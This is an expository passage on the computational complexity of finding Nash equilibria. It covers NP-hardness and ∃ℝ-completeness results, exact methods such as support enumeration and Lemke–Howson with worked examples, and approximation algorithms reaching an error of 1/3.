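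Conitzer and Sandholm's *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves most of these results, and some stronger ones, with a single construction. It starts from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause is a list of literals, which are variables or their negations, and at least one literal in each clause must be true.

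The construction turns the formula into a two-player game. Both players have the same actions: one for each literal, each variable and each clause, plus a default action. A player's payoffs are as follows, where ε is a small positive number.

| Player's action | Opponent plays a literal | Opponent plays a variable or clause | Opponent plays the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | n − 1, but n − 4 against its own negation | n − 4 | 0 |
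| Variable | n, but 0 against its own two literals | n − 4 | 0 |
| Clause | n, but 0 against the literals in it | n − 4 | 0 |
| Default | n − 1 | n − 1 | ε |

If both players choose the default, each gets ε and would get 0 by switching alone, so this is always an equilibrium. Every other equilibrium corresponds to a solution of the formula.

Conitzer and Sandholm's example is the formula "(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", which is true when x₁ and x₂ are both true or both false. Here n = 2. Suppose the opponent plays the literals x₁ and x₂ with probability 1/2 each, which represents setting both variables to true. Playing x₁, x₂ or the default action then gives a payoff of 1. Playing any variable or clause gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The two negated literals give less. No action does better than x₁ and x₂, so both players mixing them evenly is an equilibrium.

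Now suppose the opponent plays x₁ and "not x₂", which represents setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false. This choice violates the second clause because neither literal occurs in it. Playing that clause therefore gives a payoff of 2 every time, so the players are not in equilibrium. The clause actions rule out choices that violate the formula.

The variable actions prevent the players from skipping any variable. If the opponent plays the two literals of some variable with total probability below 1/n, playing that variable gives an expected payoff of more than n − 1.

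The default rules out all other equilibria. When neither player chooses it, their payoffs add up to at most 2(n − 1), and to less if either plays a variable or a clause, or if their literals contradict each other. If any of these cases occurred with positive probability, at least one player would average less than n − 1 and would do better by switching to the default. No equilibrium mixes literals with the default either, because a player whose opponent plays the default with any positive probability strictly prefers to play it too. That leaves equilibria in which the players agree on one literal for each variable and play each of these literals with probability 1/n.

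So if the formula has no solution, the game has one equilibrium, in which each player gets ε. Each solution adds an equilibrium in which each gets n − 1. An algorithm that could answer any of the following questions quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly:

- Is there an equilibrium with a total payoff of at least 2(n − 1)?
- Is there a second equilibrium?
- Is there an equilibrium in which a player never uses a given action? (Ask about the default.)
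- Is there an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a given action? (Ask about the literal x₁. The answer is yes if the formula has a solution with x₁ true, and deciding that is also NP-complete.)

With two players these questions are NP-complete. They are in NP because the supports of a suitable equilibrium are a short proof that it exists. Once the supports are known, only linear conditions remain, and a computer can solve those in polynomial time. The fourth question also matters for algorithms that search for equilibria by guessing supports. They would be faster if they could guess only supports that include a particular action, but it is NP-hard to tell whether any equilibrium includes that action.

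Accepting an equilibrium that is only fairly good does not make the problem easier. An algorithm that guaranteed even a thousandth of the best total payoff could still distinguish the two kinds of game, because ε can be arbitrarily small. This argument covers exact equilibria but not profiles with some regret.

NP-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness because it assumes only that P differs from NP, but it still concerns the worst case. For example, the matching game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria, but the best ones are easy to identify because they are those in which both players settle on the same action.

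### Counting equilibria

The constructed game has one more equilibrium than the formula has solutions, so counting equilibria is at least as hard as counting solutions. Such counting problems form the class #P, which includes counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The hardest problems in #P are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, because a count shows whether any solutions exist.

Some games have infinitely many equilibria, but counting the connected clusters they form is no easier than counting individual equilibria. The same proof applies because every equilibrium in the constructed game is a cluster by itself.

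### Three or more players

With three players, the supports are no longer a short proof, because the remaining conditions are not linear.

In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing strategies together. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm showed that a computer can quickly check a proposed strong equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, and concluded that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, point out that this argument is mistaken, because a game may have strong equilibria but none whose probabilities are fractions, and even when it has one, writing down the fractions could take exponentially many digits.

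The right complexity class for these questions is ∃ℝ, which is based on the existential theory of the reals. This theory is the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that …", where the rest combines polynomial equations and inequalities using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "there is an x such that x · x = 2" is true for real numbers but would be false if x had to be a fraction. ∃ℝ contains every yes-or-no problem that reduces to deciding whether a statement of this form is true. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) lists many ∃ℝ-complete problems, including deciding whether a given number of guards can watch every point of a gallery with straight walls.

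Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, because real variables restricted to 0 and 1 can represent false and true. John Canny proved that a computer can solve every problem in ∃ℝ using a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. Nobody has proved that ∃ℝ is larger than NP, but Schaefer and colleagues report that most researchers expect it to be.

Marcus Schaefer and Daniel Štefankovič proved the first completeness result about equilibria, for the problem of deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium in which no action has probability above 1/2. Other researchers then proved that the questions about payoffs, supports and a second equilibrium are also complete. Berthelsen and Hansen show that most of these questions stay hard even if the three players' payoffs always sum to zero.

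The construction starts from a system of equations whose terms all have the form axᵢyⱼ, where a is a coefficient. The numbers x₁, …, xₘ are at least zero and sum to 1, and so are y₁, …, yₘ, so each list can serve as probabilities. Player 2 picks an index i with probability xᵢ, and player 3 picks an index j with probability yⱼ. Player 1 picks an equation and a plus or minus sign. If player 1 picks plus, player 1 gets 2a and the others get −a each, where a is the coefficient of xᵢyⱼ in the chosen equation. If player 1 picks minus, the signs of all three payoffs are reversed.

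Each equation has zero on its right-hand side, and player 1's expected payoff is then plus or minus twice the left-hand side of the equation it chooses. If x and y solve the system, player 1 gets 0 from every action and so can choose evenly among all of them. The signs then cancel, and players 2 and 3 also get 0 whatever they do. If x and y violate some equation, player 1 can get more than 0 by choosing that equation with the right sign. An equilibrium in which everyone gets 0 therefore exists exactly when the system has a solution.

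For example, the equations x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ = 0 and x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ − x₂y₂ = 0 produce a game with only 16 combinations of actions and whole-number payoffs between −2 and 2. The first equation implies x₁ = y₁, and the second then becomes 2x₁² = 1. So in any equilibrium where every player gets 0, players 2 and 3 each play their first action with the irrational probability √½.

The equilibrium with the highest total payoff can require irrational probabilities even when other equilibria of the same game use only simple fractions. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, describe a game with three players in a row, each affected only by their neighbours. The game has an equilibrium for every probability u that the first player chooses a certain action. At u = 0, all the probabilities are 0 or 1/2 and the total payoff is 2. The highest total payoff in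 any equilibrium is about 2.03, and it occurs only at u = √5 − 2.

Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium whose probabilities are all fractions may be even harder. Berthelsen and Hansen relate this problem to deciding statements like those above, but with the numbers restricted to fractions. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can decide all such statements, however long it runs.

### Equilibria on a line

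Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that it is easy to find the equilibria of a two-player game that lie on a given straight line through the set of strategy profiles. They believe that nobody had considered this problem before.

The line enters the set of profiles at one point and leaves at another, and all the profiles strictly between have the same supports, so there are at most three pairs of supports to check, however large the game is. A plane cuts the set in a polygon with at most n sides, where n is the total number of actions, so there are at most 2n + 1 pairs, one for the interior and one for each side and corner. An affine subspace of dimension d (a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent) meets at most n^O(d) pairs, meaning n to the power of some constant times d. Checking each pair means solving linear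 equations, so the search takes polynomial time for any fixed d.

The problem becomes NP-hard if d can grow with the size of the game, even if it grows only as a small fixed power of that size. The extreme case is a hyperplane, the set of points that satisfy one linear equation. One such equation is "the row player plays x₁ with probability 1/n". In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the equilibria that satisfy this equation are exactly those that represent solutions with x₁ true.

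Biggar and colleagues needed the result for lines to study whether players can learn an equilibrium. Defenders of equilibrium often reply to hardness results that players will eventually reach one. A learning dynamic is a rule for how the players adjust from each profile. The simplest dynamic that always converges moves the players in a straight line toward one fixed equilibrium, wherever they start. If a computer could calculate its steps quickly, one step would give a line containing an equilibrium, and checking three pairs of supports would find it. Every problem in PPAD would then have a polynomial-time algorithm.

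Another dynamic divides the profiles into regions and leads from each region to a different equilibrium. Every step points directly at the equilibrium if the game has only one, but if there are several, a step from a random starting point almost never points directly at any of them. Computing these steps quickly would therefore let us decide quickly whether a second equilibrium exists, which is NP-hard.

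Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some dynamic with quickly computable steps converges to an equilibrium in every game, then every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. The conjecture is difficult to prove because such a dynamic could take exponentially many steps to converge, so its existence would not directly give a polynomial-time algorithm.

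## How are the equilibria of a two-player game found?

Zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses, have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding equilibria, unlike two-player games in general. The methods for general two-player games use many of the same techniques.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game the two players' payoffs cancel, so one number per cell describes the game. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the column player pays the row player the amount below. A negative amount means that the row player pays the column player.

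| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3 | −2 |
| Tails | −2 | 1 |

A cautious row player looks for probabilities x₁ and x₂ that make the worst case as good as possible:

maximise v, subject to 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ v, −2x₁ + x₂ ≥ v, x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, a problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. The solution is to show heads with probability 3/8, which guarantees v = −1/8. A cautious column player minimises the most they might have to pay:

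minimise u, subject to 3y₁ − 2y₂ ≤ u, −2y₁ + y₂ ≤ u, y₁ + y₂ = 1 and y₁, y₂ ≥ 0.

The solution is again to show heads with probability 3/8, which gives u = −1/8. The column player therefore gains at least 1/8 per round on average, although the four numbers in the table add up to zero.

If each player follows such a strategy, the expected payment is at least v and at most u, so v cannot exceed u. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best v and the best u are equal. The row player then gets the most that the column player's strategy allows, and the column player pays the least that the row player's strategy allows, so neither can gain by switching. Conversely, every equilibrium of a zero-sum game consists of solutions to these two programs. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) traces this connection between zero-sum games and linear programming to John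 von Neumann and George Dantzig in the late 1940s.

Linear programs have polynomial-time algorithms, so we can find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in polynomial time. The two players can solve their programs separately. If there are several solutions, any solution for the row player forms an equilibrium with any solution for the column player, and the expected payment is always the same.

To see what goes wrong in other games, write A for the row player's payoffs and B for the column player's. Let u and w be the highest expected payoffs that the row player and the column player could get from any single action. The two players' regrets then add up to

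u + w − Σᵢⱼ xᵢ (Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ) yⱼ,

and a profile is an equilibrium exactly when this is zero. In a zero-sum game Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ is always zero, so only the linear part u + w remains. In other games the unknown x's and y's multiply each other, and linear programming no longer applies directly.

### Guessing the supports

Support enumeration avoids these products by guessing which actions each player uses. In the 3-by-2 game from the first section, suppose the row player uses rows 2 and 3 and the column player uses both columns. Let p be the probability of row 2 and q the probability of left. Each player must be indifferent between the actions they use:

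- The column player is indifferent if 2p + 3(1 − p) = 6p + (1 − p), so p = 1/3.
- The row player is indifferent if 2q + 5(1 − q) = 6(1 − q), so q = 1/3.

Both numbers are valid probabilities. Rows 2 and 3 each yield a payoff of 4, and the unused row 1 yields only 3, so this is an equilibrium.

The guess that the row player mixes rows 1 and 3 fails for two reasons. The column player would be indifferent only if row 1 had probability 2, which is impossible. The row player would be indifferent between rows 1 and 3 at q = 1/2, where both give a payoff of 3, but row 2 would give 3.5.

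Von Stengel calls a game non-degenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions in its support. At an equilibrium of such a game, every column in use is a best response to the row player's strategy, so the column player's support cannot be larger than the row player's. The same argument applies with the players swapped, so the supports have equal size. With m rows and n columns, the number of equal-size pairs is one less than the number of ways to choose n items from m + n. For the 3-by-2 game that gives nine pairs, three of which yield equilibria.

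If each player has 10 actions, there are 184,755 pairs of equal-sized supports, which a computer can check quickly. With 100 actions each, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham therefore proposed trying small supports of equal size first. This works well when some equilibrium uses few actions, which is usual when payoffs are random, but badly when every equilibrium uses many.

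### Following labels from corner to corner

The Lemke–Howson algorithm, which Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published in 1964, follows a path instead of guessing. It labels the three rows 1, 2 and 3, left 4 and right 5. A strategy has the labels of the player's own actions that it does not use and of the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action is either unused or a best response, which means that the two strategies together have all five labels.

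Labels become easy to track if we rescale each strategy so that the opponent's best action pays exactly 1. The row player's strategy is then a point (x₁, x₂, x₃) that satisfies these inequalities:

- x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₃ ≥ 0 (labels 1, 2 and 3)
- 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 (label 4)
- 2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 (label 5)

The column player's strategy is a point (y₄, y₅) that satisfies these:

- 3y₄ + 3y₅ ≤ 1, 2y₄ + 5y₅ ≤ 1 and 6y₅ ≤ 1 (labels 1, 2 and 3)
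- y₄ ≥ 0 and y₅ ≥ 0 (labels 4 and 5)

A point has a label when the corresponding inequality holds with equality. The inequalities define two flat-sided shapes called best-response polytopes. Here the row player's polytope is a solid with six corners, each with three labels, and the column player's is a pentagon with two labels at each corner. Dividing a point's coordinates by their sum turns them back into probabilities. The method requires each player's best payoff to be positive, which we can always ensure by adding a constant to all payoffs.

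The algorithm starts with both points at zero. Together they have all five labels, but all-zero probabilities do not form a strategy, so this is only an artificial equilibrium. We choose one label to drop, say 2, and move the point that has it along an edge of its shape to the next corner, where it picks up another label. If both points now have the new label, the point that already had it drops it and moves next. Each move is a pivot, and the algorithm stops when one of the points picks up label 2.

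| | x | Labels of x | y | Labels of y | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 | none |
| Pivot 1 | (0, 1/6, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 0) | 4, 5 | 5 |
| Pivot 2 | (0, 1/6, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 | 3 |
| Pivot 3 | (0, 1/8, 1/4) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Pivot 4 | (0, 1/8, 1/4) | 1, 4, 5 | (1/12, 1/6) | 2, 3 | none |

Each pivot increases one coordinate until an inequality stops it.

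1. Dropping label 2 means increasing x₂. The inequality for label 4 would allow x₂ to reach 1/2, but the one for label 5 stops it at 1/6.
2. Label 5 is now a duplicate, so y₅ increases. The inequalities for labels 1, 2 and 3 would stop it at 1/3, 1/5 and 1/6, so it stops at 1/6 and picks up label 3.
3. Dropping the other copy of label 3 means increasing x₃. To keep label 5, x₂ has to shrink to (1 − x₃)/6. The inequality for label 4 stops x₃ at 1/4.
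4. Label 4 is now a duplicate, so y₄ increases. The inequality for label 2 stops it at 1/12, before the one for label 1 would at 1/6. Label 2 is back, and the algorithm stops.

The coordinates of x add up to 3/8 and those of y to 1/4. Dividing each vector by its sum gives row probabilities (0, 1/3, 2/3) and column probabilities (1/3, 2/3), the same equilibrium we found above by support enumeration. The reciprocals of the sums are the payoffs, 4 for the row player and 8/3 for the column player.

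The path has an economic interpretation, which von Stengel credits to Robert Wilson and Antoon van den Elzen. In this interpretation, the row player receives a subsidy for choosing row 2 and chooses it, and the column player responds with right. Row 3 would now give the row player a payoff of 6, while row 2 gives 5, so a subsidy of 1 is just enough to keep row 2 in use. The row player shifts probability to row 3 until left becomes as good as right for the column player. The column player then shifts probability to left, which makes row 2 more attractive, until row 2 needs no subsidy.

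### Why the path ends

A pair of corners that lacks only label 2 has exactly one duplicate label. Either point can drop its copy, which gives the pair two connections. The path arrives by one and leaves by the other, so the next step is always determined. The path can't return to an earlier pair, because that pair would need a third connection. There are finitely many pairs, so the path must end, and it can end only at a pair with all five labels, where the only possible move is to drop label 2. This final pair is an equilibrium, because the path can't return to the artificial one it started from.

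The same argument explains why a non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. The pairs that have all labels except possibly 2 form separate paths and loops, so the number of ends is even, as in END-OF-LINE. One end is the artificial equilibrium, and the others are the equilibria of the game. The 3-by-2 game has two paths. One is in the table, and the other connects the equilibrium (row 1, left) to the one where the row player mixes rows 1 and 2. The argument also proves, without a fixed-point theorem, that an equilibrium exists, and it is one way to show that the two-player problem is in PPAD.

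Dropping a different label first can lead to a different equilibrium. In the 3-by-2 game, dropping label 1, 3 or 4 leads to row 1 with left, and dropping label 2 or 5 leads to the equilibrium in the table. No choice leads from the start to the remaining equilibrium, but we can reach it in two pivots by starting at row 1 with left and dropping label 2. According to *Equilibrium computation*, in the documentation of the widely used software package Gambit, some games have equilibria that no sequence of these paths reaches, even if we restart from known equilibria.

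In degenerate games, two inequalities can stop a pivot at the same moment, and a careless choice between them can make the algorithm cycle. The standard remedy is to break ties as if each inequality had been loosened by a different, vanishingly small amount. Ties are common in payoff tables made from games with several moves, but they have probability zero if all payoffs are random and independent.

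### Exponentially long paths

For forty years nobody knew whether Lemke–Howson paths could be exponentially long. In 2004 Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel showed that they can be, using a family of n-by-n games in which the path length grows at a rate of at least about 1.43ⁿ, whichever label is chosen first. These games are easy for support enumeration because their only equilibrium uses every action, so Savani and von Stengel also built games with more columns than rows that are hard for both methods.

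There is almost certainly no shortcut to the end of an exponentially long Lemke–Howson path. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding any equilibrium that the Lemke–Howson algorithm could return is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and researchers generally believe that it is much larger.

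Their proof starts from a stricter version of END-OF-LINE, which accepts only the end of the path that begins at the given start. In the earlier example with eight strings, the only correct answer is now 110. Checking that 110 is an end is easy, but there is no obvious quick way to check that it is the end of the path from the given start.

The main obstacle to proving hardness was the free choice of which label to drop first, because one choice might have led to an equilibrium that is easy to find. Goldberg and colleagues put two copies of a hard game inside a larger one so that, whichever label is dropped, at least one copy does not contain it. The equilibrium restricted to that copy encodes the end of the right path.

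The Lemke–Howson algorithm solves a harder problem than we need, because it finds a particular equilibrium. Finding some equilibrium is only PPAD-complete, and a method that can return any equilibrium could still be faster.

The result is more damaging for theories that predict a particular equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that players begin with fixed beliefs about each other and gradually adjust them, which traces a path to one equilibrium. Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding this equilibrium is also PSPACE-complete, even with two players. Jain's objection that a market can't find an equilibrium if a laptop can't therefore applies to this theory too.

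### Finding all equilibria

Vertex enumeration lists every corner of both polytopes and looks for pairs that have all the labels. In the 3-by-2 game, leaving out zero, the row player's solid has five corners, with these labels:

- 2, 3, 4
- 1, 3, 5
- 1, 2, 4
- 3, 4, 5
- 1, 4, 5

The pentagon's four remaining corners have labels 1 and 5, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The three combinations that contain all five labels are the equilibria.

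This is faster than checking all supports because most pairs of supports do not correspond to corners. Von Stengel bounds the number of corners with a theorem by Peter McMullen. When each player has 20 actions, a polytope has at most about 40 million corners, while there are 138 billion equal-size pairs of supports. For n-by-n games, the maximum number of corners grows roughly like 2.6ⁿ and the number of pairs like 4ⁿ. No method that lists all equilibria can avoid exponential growth entirely, since some games have exponentially many.

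In degenerate games, the equilibria are still exactly the pairs of points with all the labels, as Ickstadt and colleagues note, but some of these points are not corners. Suppose the row player gets 2 at row 1 with left and 1 everywhere else, and the column player gets 2 at row 2 with right and 1 everywhere else. Row 1 forms an equilibrium with any mixture of left and right, and right forms an equilibrium with any mixture of rows 1 and 2. The equilibria form two line segments that meet at row 1 with right. Vertex enumeration finds the three endpoints. Grouping endpoints whose strategies have all the labels in every combination then recovers the two segments.

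*Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes software for drawing and solving games, recommends finding all equilibria only for small games. For larger games, it reports that the Lemke–Howson algorithm and a related method usually find one equilibrium in reasonable time.

### Finding a chosen equilibrium

In 2005, Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer showed how to find the best equilibrium without listing them all. They wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

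Each action gets a switch b that is 1 if the player may use the action and 0 if not. Two constraints on each action replace the products of unknowns:

- the action's probability is at most b;
- the amount by which the action falls short of the player's best payoff is at most M(1 − b), where M is the largest difference between any two of that player's payoffs.

If b is 0, the first constraint forces the probability to zero and the second has no effect, while if b is 1, the second forces the action to be a best response. The solutions are therefore exactly the equilibria, and we can find the one that maximises any linear objective, such as the two players' total payoff. In the 3-by-2 game, the equilibrium with the highest total payoff has payoffs 4 and 8/3.

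Setting all the switches is the same as guessing both supports, but a solver does not have to try every setting. It first lets the undecided switches take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. The program's optimal value is an upper bound on the total payoff of any equilibrium consistent with the switches already set. If this bound is below the total payoff of the best equilibrium found so far, the solver can skip every setting of the undecided switches. The search can still take exponential time, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

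### Games that are almost zero-sum

Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald proposed measuring how far a game is from zero-sum by the rank of the table A + B, whose entries are the sums of the two players' payoffs. A table has rank 1 if every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, and rank k if it is the sum of k such tables and no fewer. Zero-sum games have rank 0.

In a rank-1 game, Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ. The column player's expected payoff from column j is then t·bⱼ minus the row player's expected payoff in that column, where t = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ. If we guess t, we can make the game zero-sum by subtracting t·bⱼ from the row player's payoffs in each column j. This does not change which rows are best responses, because the amount subtracted depends only on the column.

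We can solve that game by linear programming and then calculate Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ from the solution. If this equals the guess, the solution is an equilibrium of the original game. If it is larger, we raise the guess, and if it is smaller, we lower it. The result is at least the guess when we start from the smallest possible value and at most the guess when we start from the largest, so repeatedly halving the interval between them converges on a match. Bharat Adsul, Jugal Garg, Ruta Mehta and Milind Sohoni proved in 2011 that this method can find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. It finds only one equilibrium, although a rank-1 game can have exponentially many.

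At rank k, we guess k numbers at once. Matching them all is a fixed-point problem in k dimensions, and knowing that one guess is too high no longer tells us which part of the space to discard. Mehta later proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for rank 3 and above, but the proof does not cover rank 2.

### How the methods perform

In *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested support enumeration and the Lemke–Howson algorithm on 40 random games with 10 actions per player, 20 with 100 and 10 with 1,000. The games were both zero-sum and general, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The time limit for each run was 60 seconds, or longer if a standard approximation algorithm needed longer on the same game.

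Support enumeration was fast with 10 actions per player and ran out of time in all other cases. This fits the growth in the number of equal-sized support pairs, from 184,755 with 10 actions per player to about 9 × 10⁵⁸ with 100. The Lemke–Howson algorithm often failed even with 10 actions, because the numbers in its calculations became too large for their number format. Using 128-bit numbers helped only partly. Linear programming found equilibria of zero-sum games with 1,000 actions per player.

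Li and colleagues conclude that neither exact method is practical, especially for large games. This seems too strong for the Lemke–Howson algorithm, because they tested only the version in Nashpy, a Python library, and the failures came from its arithmetic rather than long paths. Bruno Codenotti, Stefano De Rossi and Marino Pagan wrote their own implementation in 2008 and found that its running time on random games grew roughly as a degree-seven polynomial. A variant designed to cope with a bad choice of first label took only linear time.

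The comparisons also depend heavily on the test games. Sandholm and colleagues first used games from GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators based on situations from economics and computer science. On these, their mixed-integer method was faster than the Lemke–Howson algorithm but slower than Porter, Nudelman and Shoham's support enumeration. On games they generated so that all equilibria have medium-sized supports, the Lemke–Howson algorithm was fastest, and the mixed-integer method was far faster than support enumeration. For finding the best equilibrium, the mixed-integer method was orders of magnitude faster than extended versions of the other two.

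## Is an approximate equilibrium easier to find?

Every exact method for general two-player games can take exponential time. An approximate equilibrium may be good enough if players ignore small gains. As before, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and no player's regret may exceed ε. Such an equilibrium is easier to find if ε stays fixed as the game grows. The hardness result of Chen and colleagues covers only values of ε that shrink as a power of the number of actions, n.

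### Sampling from an unknown equilibrium

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium simple enough to find by trying all the candidates. Their proof starts from an exact equilibrium, which must exist even if nobody knows it. They draw k actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats, and let each player choose among their own draws with equal probability. If the row player draws rows 2, 3 and 3, the new strategy is to play row 2 with probability 1/3 and row 3 with probability 2/3.

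The payoff of any row against the column player's k draws is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from its expected value by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−kε²/2), which is 2/n⁶ when k = 12 ln n/ε². The players have 2n actions between them, so the probability that at least one action's payoff is off by more than ε/2 is at most 4/n⁵. Since this is less than 1, at least one set of draws keeps every action's payoff within ε/2 of its value at the exact equilibrium.

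With those draws, neither player's regret exceeds ε. Let v be the row player's expected payoff at the exact equilibrium. Every row we drew is in the support of the row player's exact equilibrium strategy, so its expected payoff was v and is now at least v − ε/2. No row's expected payoff is now more than v + ε/2, so the row player can gain at most ε by switching. The same holds for the column player.

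A computer can find such a profile without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying every list of k actions for each player and checking the regrets. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2014) give the running time as n^O(log n/ε²) in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. With 1,024 actions, for example, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

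The method is impractical for games of ordinary size. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 5,500 draws per player, although each player has only 100 actions. A tighter calculation reduces this to about 1,200, which is still too many. For ε = 0.1, the original formula requires fewer draws than there are actions only when n is above roughly 11,200, and at that size there are far too many lists to search. The result matters mainly because it shows that allowing a fixed error makes the problem easier in principle.

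### An error of one half

A much larger error allows a very simple algorithm, which Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published in 2006:

1. Pick any row.
2. Find the column player's best response to it.
3. Find the row player's best response to that column.

The column player plays the column from step 2, and the row player plays the rows from steps 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each.

Neither player's regret exceeds 1/2. The row player plays a best response half the time, with no regret, and has regret of at most 1 the other half, so the average is at most 1/2. The column player's choice is a best response to the first row. Its regret against the second row is at most 1, and that row is played with probability 1/2.

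In the 3-by-2 example with payoffs divided by 6, suppose we start from row 3. The column player's best response is left, and the row player's best response to left is row 1. The output mixes rows 1 and 3 equally against left. The row player gets 0.25 but could get 0.5 from row 1 alone, so their regret is 0.25. The column player gets 0.5 from left and would get 0.25 from right, so their regret is zero. Starting from row 1 would have given the exact equilibrium in which the players choose row 1 and left.

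The output uses at most two rows and one column, and no algorithm restricted to such small supports can guarantee an error below 1/2. Deng and colleagues describe the argument, which is due to Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi. In some large games, every cell gives one player 1 and the other 0, and for any small set of one player's actions, the other player has a single action that beats them all. In any profile with small supports, one player therefore gets at most 1/2 and could get 1 by switching to such an action.

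### Descending to one third

By 2007, algorithms that solve linear programs had reduced the error to about 0.364. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis then reduced it to 0.3393 with a different approach. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) describes their approach in detail.

The method adjusts the strategy profile step by step to reduce the larger of the two players' regrets. At each profile, a linear program finds the direction in which this larger regret falls fastest. The method stops when no direction lowers it appreciably. This can happen at a local minimum well above the global minimum, where both players still have a sizeable regret g.

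The linear program also provides a way to move past the stopping point. Every linear program has a companion program, called its dual, and the dual solution at the stopping point gives a new strategy for each player and a single weight ρ between 0 and 1. If both players switch to their new strategies, the row player gets at least g/ρ and the column player at least g/(1 − ρ).

When ρ is 1/2, each player gets at least 2g. No payoff exceeds 1, so neither player's regret exceeds 1 − 2g. If g is above 1/3, then 1 − 2g is below 1/3, so the better of the two profiles always has regret at most 1/3.

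Other values of ρ can allow a larger regret. With g = 0.34 and ρ = 0.6, for example, the row player's guaranteed payoff falls to about 0.57, which allows a regret of 0.43. Tsaknakis and Spirakis handle these cases by letting one player mix their old and new strategies, which limits the worst-case regret to 0.3393. Fifteen years later, Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Markakis reduced this to 1/3 by adding another candidate, a best response to an equal mixture of the opponent's old and new strategies. Because the descent stops slightly early, the exact guarantees are 0.3393 + δ and 1/3 + δ, where δ can be as small as we like.

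Both algorithms do as badly as their guarantees allow on some games, so a sharper analysis could not improve those guarantees. Tsaknakis and Spirakis had suggested that further progress might need a radically different method, perhaps a randomised one.

### Automating the search for algorithms

Many of these algorithms combine the same few operations, such as best responses, mixtures and linear programs. Proving a guarantee for a new combination could take a dozen pages of inequalities. *The Search-and-Mix Paradigm in Approximate Nash Equilibrium Algorithms* (2023) took a first step towards automating such proofs. In *A Computer-aided Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Li, Li and Deng (2024) introduced LegoNE, a small programming language whose commands are these operations. Its analyser computes a guarantee for any program written in the language.

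The three-step algorithm for 1/2 shows how the analyser works. Let a be the row player's regret for the first row against the chosen column, and b the column player's regret against the second row. Each step of the algorithm contributes facts about regrets:

- The column is a best response to the first row, so the column player's regret there is 0.
- The second row is a best response to the column, so the row player's regret there is 0.
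- Equal mixing makes the row player's final regret a/2 and the column player's at most b/2.

When a and b lie between 0 and 1, the larger final regret can reach 1/2 but cannot exceed it.

A best response satisfies infinitely many inequalities, one for each strategy the player could have used instead. LegoNE keeps only the inequalities about strategies that appear in the program, and treats every payoff and regret as an unknown number that isn't tied to a particular game. The resulting problem has the same size however many actions the players have, so solving it once proves the guarantee for every game. The bound may be too pessimistic, because some numbers that satisfy the inequalities may not come from any game.

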